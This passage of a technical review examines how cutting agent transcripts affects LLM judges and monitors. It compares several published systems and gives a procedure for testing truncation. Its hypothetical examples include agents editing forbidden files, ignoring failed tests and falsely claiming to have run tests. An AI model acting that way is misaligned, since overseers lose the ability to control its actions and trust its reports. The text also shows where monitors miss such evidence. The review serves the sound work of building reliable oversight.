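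Dropping both outputs and reasoning could reduce a judge's accuracy by more than the sum of the reductions from dropping each alone. For example, if a test fails and the agent notes this in its reasoning, the judge can learn of the failure from either the output or the reasoning, but not if both are dropped.

The argument about agents' self-reports is a good reason to distrust their reasoning, but not to drop tool outputs, which a judge needs to check those reports. Tool calls can also mislead a judge that can't see their results, which is probably why action histories made verdicts on web agents more generous.

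The strict view is most useful when a rule applies to the calls themselves and the judge has the rule, such as a ban on deleting files or emailing outsiders. Ordinary code can catch forbidden calls that are easy to list, as it did with many of Mohammadi's planted faults and with AgentAbstain's false refusals. A language model is more useful when the same harm can take many forms, as with shell commands.

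The case for dropping the reasoning and keeping the tool outputs is stronger for other errors. Lin and colleagues' evaluator reads transcripts in this form, but it checks each run against a detailed specification of the required evidence and actions, so its results don't show how well a language-model judge would do without such a specification.

Keeping the outputs can undo most of the reduction in length. A team could instead keep only the outputs of lookups that come before a payment, a deletion or another consequential action, along with the result of that action. That would preserve the evidence in the refund example, but none of these studies has tested this approach.

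## What published evaluation systems cut and disclose

Papers that describe a judge usually state how much of the input they cut, but few measure how much the cuts hurt its judgments. *StopLoss* and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* work within fixed budgets. In *Counsel*, the judge reads a run only up to the step it is judging. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Our Own Jev*, describe a judge at PayPal that sorts records of coding sessions using a short computed summary. Abramovich and Chechik (2025), in *AblationBench*, use agents as judges, with software that drops old tool outputs from their context. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, found and removed an undisclosed limit in the benchmark.

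### The rules in use

| System | What the judge reads | Limit | Mark at the cut | Comparison with a fuller view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StopLoss* | Last three steps | 700 characters per action, 900 per observation, 1,600 tokens in all | Yes, where text is missing from the middle | None in the main results: all monitors and judges read the same windows |
| *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* | Task, step being scored, and the latest earlier steps that fit | 8,192 tokens | Steps carry numbers, which may reveal a gap | None: one budget for every dataset |
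| Weng and colleagues | Computed summary of the session | First 200 characters of the request, plus counts and yes/no facts | Not applicable: a summary replaces the log | None: the judge that supplied the labels read the same summary |
| *Counsel* | What the agent had at that step, and what it then wrote | Nothing after the judged step | The log ends at the judged step | Only the human reviewers saw the whole run |
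| Abramovich and Chechik | The judge's own recent tool outputs | Last five | Earlier outputs collapsed | None: one default for all agent judges |
| Pall, before the fix | Question, reference answer, model's answer | 600, 300 and 500 characters | Undisclosed | Yes: 52 of 449 verdicts changed |

Studies of web agents have tested their views more often, as He and colleagues did with screenshots.

*StopLoss* marks only some of the text it cuts. The mark appears when the window exceeds 1,600 tokens, but three steps at their maximum lengths hold 3 × (700 + 900) = 4,800 characters, or roughly 1,200 tokens of ordinary English. The token limit therefore applies mainly to code and dense logs. The character limits probably remove more text, and the paper describes no mark for them. The window also omits the task, so the judge has to infer from three steps what the agent was trying to do.

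Six general-purpose models read these windows and estimated the chance that the run would fail. Their score was AUC, the probability that a failed run receives a higher risk estimate than a successful run that had spent a similar amount, where 0.5 is chance. On the 500-task SWE-bench Verified benchmark, three GPT-5.6 models scored between 0.600 and 0.633 on GPT-5.6 Luna's runs, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.747 on Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs. Three clipped steps evidently retain some signs of failure, but the comparison doesn't measure how much more the same judges would find in the full log.

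The *StopLoss* results show why a team might accept the loss. Running 425 of the Verified tasks to completion with GPT-5.6 Luna cost $28.44. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on those runs cost $33.20, even though each check read only a short window, and checks on full logs would have cost more.

Dropping the oldest steps has a particular drawback for *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, which reads a model's internal states instead of asking for a written verdict. Its method gives each step an error score, then passes part of the score of later steps back to the earlier steps they depend on, because an early mistake often produces more obvious errors later. If the budget drops an early step from a later step's input, the method can't pass any of the later step's score back to it, and so loses the links it needs between later errors and the early mistakes that caused them.

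With Qwen3.5-9B, passing scores back raised accuracy by 8.5 points on a dataset whose runs have at most 10 turns, and by 1.2 to 2.3 points on three datasets whose runs average 21 to 52 turns. Lost links would produce this pattern, but the datasets also differ in their agents and tasks. Running the method with a larger budget would test whether lost links are the cause.

*Counsel* keeps everything before the judged step, so the judge has all the earlier evidence that the agent still had. In the 40-step example, the judge's input would include the project rule when the agent edits the migration, the test failure when the agent moves on, and both when the agent makes its final claim. The input grows with each step, so forty calls would take about 2 million tokens, twenty times the length of the log.

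The judge in *Counsel* does not see the result of the tool call it is judging or anything the agent did afterwards. A monitor has the same limit when it must decide while the agent is still running. Without the later steps, a sensible intermediate step can look like a mistake, and *Counsel* gives an example of a judge flagging one too early. Human reviewers, who could read the rest of the run, agreed with the strongest judge about the location of an error for about 88% of its flags. The other 12% may include flags the judge would not have raised if it had seen the later steps, but the study doesn't separate these. Reviewers examined only flagged steps, so the data also don't show which errors the judge missed.

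### A summary in place of the log

The PayPal judge decides whether a session belongs in a training set for coding models. It determines whether the session is coding work, whether it concerns PayPal's engineering domain, and which of eight kinds of work it contains. A script that doesn't use a model counts turns, tool calls and errors, and lists the tools, file types and frameworks. It also records whether the agent committed code, pushed it, ran tests or built the project.

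Using summaries makes the judge cheap to run. Weng and colleagues estimate the computing cost at about $0.06 per 1,000 sessions for their smaller model, compared with $6.30 for a frontier model that read the same summaries and wrote out its reasoning. On 200 held-out sessions, their two trained judges matched the frontier model's labels 83% to 85% of the time on the coding question, 91% to 92.5% on the company-domain question, and 68% to 69.5% on the eight-way question.

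These figures measure how well a small model imitates a larger one that was missing the same text. If the summary doesn't show the nature of a session, both models lack that information. Weng and colleagues give a likely example, noting that counts and file types often don't show whether an edit adds a feature or changes an existing one. Their judges recognised only 2 and 3 of the 18 sessions labelled as new-feature work. Finding out how many of those 18 labels were right would require labels from a reader of the whole session.

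A summary like this may still be enough to judge whether a session is coding work, since a list of edited source files nearly answers that question. It would be useless for judging whether the agent broke a rule or ignored a test result, because it records that a test ran but not whether it passed. A team that changes the question therefore needs to retest its limit.

### An undisclosed limit on a judge's input

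Pall's benchmark, IndiaFinBench, has 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A 3.8-billion-parameter model, phi4-mini, judged 4,128 answers from twelve models against reference answers. The benchmark uses single questions and answers, not agent runs, but the error could occur in any judging pipeline.

The judging script cut each question to 600 characters, each reference to 300 and each model's answer to 500. Pall removed these limits and re-judged the 449 rows in which the script had cut the reference or the answer. The verdict changed in 52 of them (11.6%), with 19 going from incorrect to correct and 33 from correct to incorrect.

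About one in nine of the affected verdicts changed after the fix, but the changes largely cancelled out. The number of answers judged correct fell by 14 out of 4,128, or 0.3 percentage points, so a check of average accuracy alone could have made the limits look harmless. The affected rows came mostly from five of the twelve models, so the limits could shift the comparison between models by more than they shifted the average.

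Truncation could plausibly explain the changes in both directions. The benchmark told models to show their calculations on numerical questions, so the final figure could fall after the 500th character. A judge that can't see the figure may reject a correct answer, or accept a wrong one because the visible working looks sound. However, Pall re-judged only the cut rows. Without a second pass over the uncut rows, we can't tell how many of the 52 changes came from missing text and how many from ordinary variation in the judge.

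Removing the limits didn't restore all the text, because the collection software had already cut the answers to 200, 300 or 500 characters, depending on the script, when it saved them. Of the 4,128 saved answers, 554 (13.4%) were exactly the maximum length for their model, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the share was 31.1%. No later judge can recover the text that was cut. Similarly, if a logging tool clips each of an agent's outputs before storing it, the supposedly full log is also incomplete.

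Pall tested whether saving shortened answers explained the paper's main finding, that models rank very differently under exact matching than under a judge. On the 190 questions for which no model's answer had reached its limit, DeepSeek-R1-Distill still came last under exact matching and still tied for first when an answer counted as correct if either the match or the judge accepted it.

The repaired script measures the longest combination of question, reference and answer, and sets the judge's context window to fit it with a 25% margin. It checks every prompt against that window and records the result with the verdicts. All 4,128 prompts fit in a window of 2,048 tokens, so the limits had saved very little.

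### Limits borrowed from agents

Agents also have a length problem, because each turn sends the whole history back to the model. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested two remedies on SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. Tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

Observation masking keeps the agent's reasoning and actions in full but replaces every tool output from before the last ten turns with a short placeholder. A second method uses a model to summarise older turns, 21 at a time, and leaves the last ten unchanged. Each version of the agent attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 turns per task.

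| Agent's model | Solved: full history | Solved: masking | Solved: summaries | Cost per task: full history | Cost per task: masking | Cost per task: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
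| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups and saved about 10% in the fifth. The share of solved tasks changed by less than three points in four set-ups, which is within the margin of error. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, the share fell by 4 points under masking and 9 under summaries, and Lindenbauer and colleagues report both drops as statistically significant. Their conclusion that simple masking does as well as summarising is well supported for this agent, but a claim of no loss holds in only four of the five set-ups.

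Judges can also inherit this practice from the software they run on. AblationBench tests whether models can plan ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to find out what it contributes. Some of its judges are agents that run on SWE-agent and match the proposed experiments with the ones in a paper or its reviews. These judges use SWE-agent's default, which keeps the last five tool outputs and collapses earlier ones. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that keeping ten worked best in their tests with an agent.

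The default probably does little harm in AblationBench, where the judges compare short lists and use tools only to create and edit files. It would matter more for a judge that opens a long log piece by piece. If that judge read the 40-step example in ten pieces of four steps, it would have only steps 21 to 40 in context when it reached its verdict. The project rule at step 3 and the forbidden edit at step 9 would be missing unless the judge had written them down or reread them.

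Screenshot limits can travel in the same way, as WebVoyager's limit of 15 did when Logeswaran and colleagues reused it.

### Why an agent's success is weak evidence for a judge

Under masking, an agent sees each tool output for ten turns before a placeholder replaces it. Anything the agent writes about the output in that time stays in its context for the rest of the run. A judge given the masked log of a finished run sees only the last ten outputs and what the agent wrote about the earlier ones.

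In the 40-step example, the masked log has 36,250 tokens, made up of 15,000 for the task, reasoning and calls, and ten outputs of 2,125 each. It lacks the rule from step 3 and the test failure from step 22, so a judge can't establish any of the three errors from it. Clipping every output at both ends gave a shorter log that kept the evidence for all three.

An agent can also recover missing information by reopening a file or rerunning a test, but a judge with a fixed input cannot. An agent needs enough information from the log to choose its next action, while a judge needs evidence that can contradict what the agent wrote. Masking removes that evidence and keeps everything the agent wrote.

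The solve rate doesn't count many of the errors a judge has to catch. SWE-bench Verified runs tests on the final code, so an agent that edits a forbidden file or claims to have run a test it never ran still solves the task if the code passes. Masking could make such errors more common without changing any number in the table. Qwen3-Coder solved 267 tasks with its full history and 274 with masking, but these totals don't show how many it solved only with the full history.

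Masking might help a judge find errors whose evidence remains, because irrelevant output may distract a judge as much as an agent. The masked view is therefore worth testing with a judge, but the agent's solve rate can't replace that test.

Masking also makes "full log" ambiguous, because the stored log may contain the original outputs even though the agent was working from placeholders. A judge that reads the originals can tell whether the agent broke a rule, but it may blame the agent for forgetting text that was no longer in its context. If the judge reads only what the agent had, as in *Counsel*, it can assess whether each step was reasonable but may miss the broken rule. The choice of baseline therefore depends on whether the team wants to know if the agent broke a rule or if its steps were reasonable.

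### How a team can test its own cut

A team can measure the effect of a cut with its existing judge and a few hundred runs:

1. Check that the full log is complete. Count the tokens in every prompt before sending it, and look for stored outputs that all stop at the same length, as 554 of Pall's saved answers did.
2. Collect real runs with human verdicts, and add pairs of clean and faulty runs. Plant the faults early, in the middle and late, and place the evidence in calls, tool outputs and replies. Before calling any judge, count the pairs that become identical after the cut.
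3. Judge the same runs in both views, with the same model, instructions and settings, and at about the same time.
4. Judge the full logs a second time to find out how often the verdict changes when the view does not.
5. Report the loss separately for each type of error, using paired discrimination for the planted faults.
6. Put a visible mark at every cut, tell the judge what it means, and let the judge answer that it cannot decide.

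Judging the cut and full logs at the same time matters because old verdicts go out of date. Weng and colleagues had two frontier judges relabel 500 sessions. The judges agreed on 376, but their shared label matched the stored one on only 101 of those. A team that compared new verdicts on cut logs with old verdicts on full logs could mistake the effects of a changed model, prompt or set of categories for effects of the cut.

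Judging the same logs twice measures the noise in a judge's verdicts. The judge that labelled Weng and colleagues' sessions contradicted its own earlier answers on 15 of 177 sessions, or 8.5%. If a team's judge were equally variable, two passes over 400 full logs would disagree on about 34 runs. If a pass over the cut logs then disagreed with the first full-log pass on 60 runs, that would be about 26 more than noise would explain.

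The loss in accuracy depends on which way the verdicts changed. Suppose the full log led to the right verdict in 40 of those 60 runs and the cut log in 20. Cutting the log then lost a net 20 correct verdicts, or 5 points of accuracy. If the changes were just noise, they would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1% of the time. Weng and colleagues used McNemar's exact test, which makes this calculation, to compare their judges.

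The number of runs limits what such a test can detect. With 200 sessions, Weng and colleagues could reliably detect a difference between their two trained judges only if it was at least 3.7 to 8.5 points, depending on the question. A team that tests 200 runs and finds no significant loss could therefore still be losing several points.

Reporting results separately for each error type shows severe losses that an average would hide. If a cut lowers detection by 60 points on ignored tool results and by 2 points on everything else, and ignored results make up 10% of the agent's faults, the average loss is 7.8 points. The same cut would cause a larger average loss for an agent that ignores tool results more often, so the team should recalculate the average when the agent changes.

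In the paired test, the mark should have fixed wording, because a count of missing tokens can reveal which run is faulty. In ordinary use, the count helps by showing the judge and any human reader how much is missing. The mark can also be used to select runs for a second reading, though Khan and T's result is a reason not to discard every verdict that carries one.

Published results should include the limit and its unit, which end of the text remains, and the share of runs the limit affected. Pall's repaired script is a partial model, since it stores the window size and the result of the length check beside the verdicts. The share of affected runs is the easiest of these to collect and one of the most informative, because the same 50,000-character limit may affect 2% of one agent's logs and 90% of another's.
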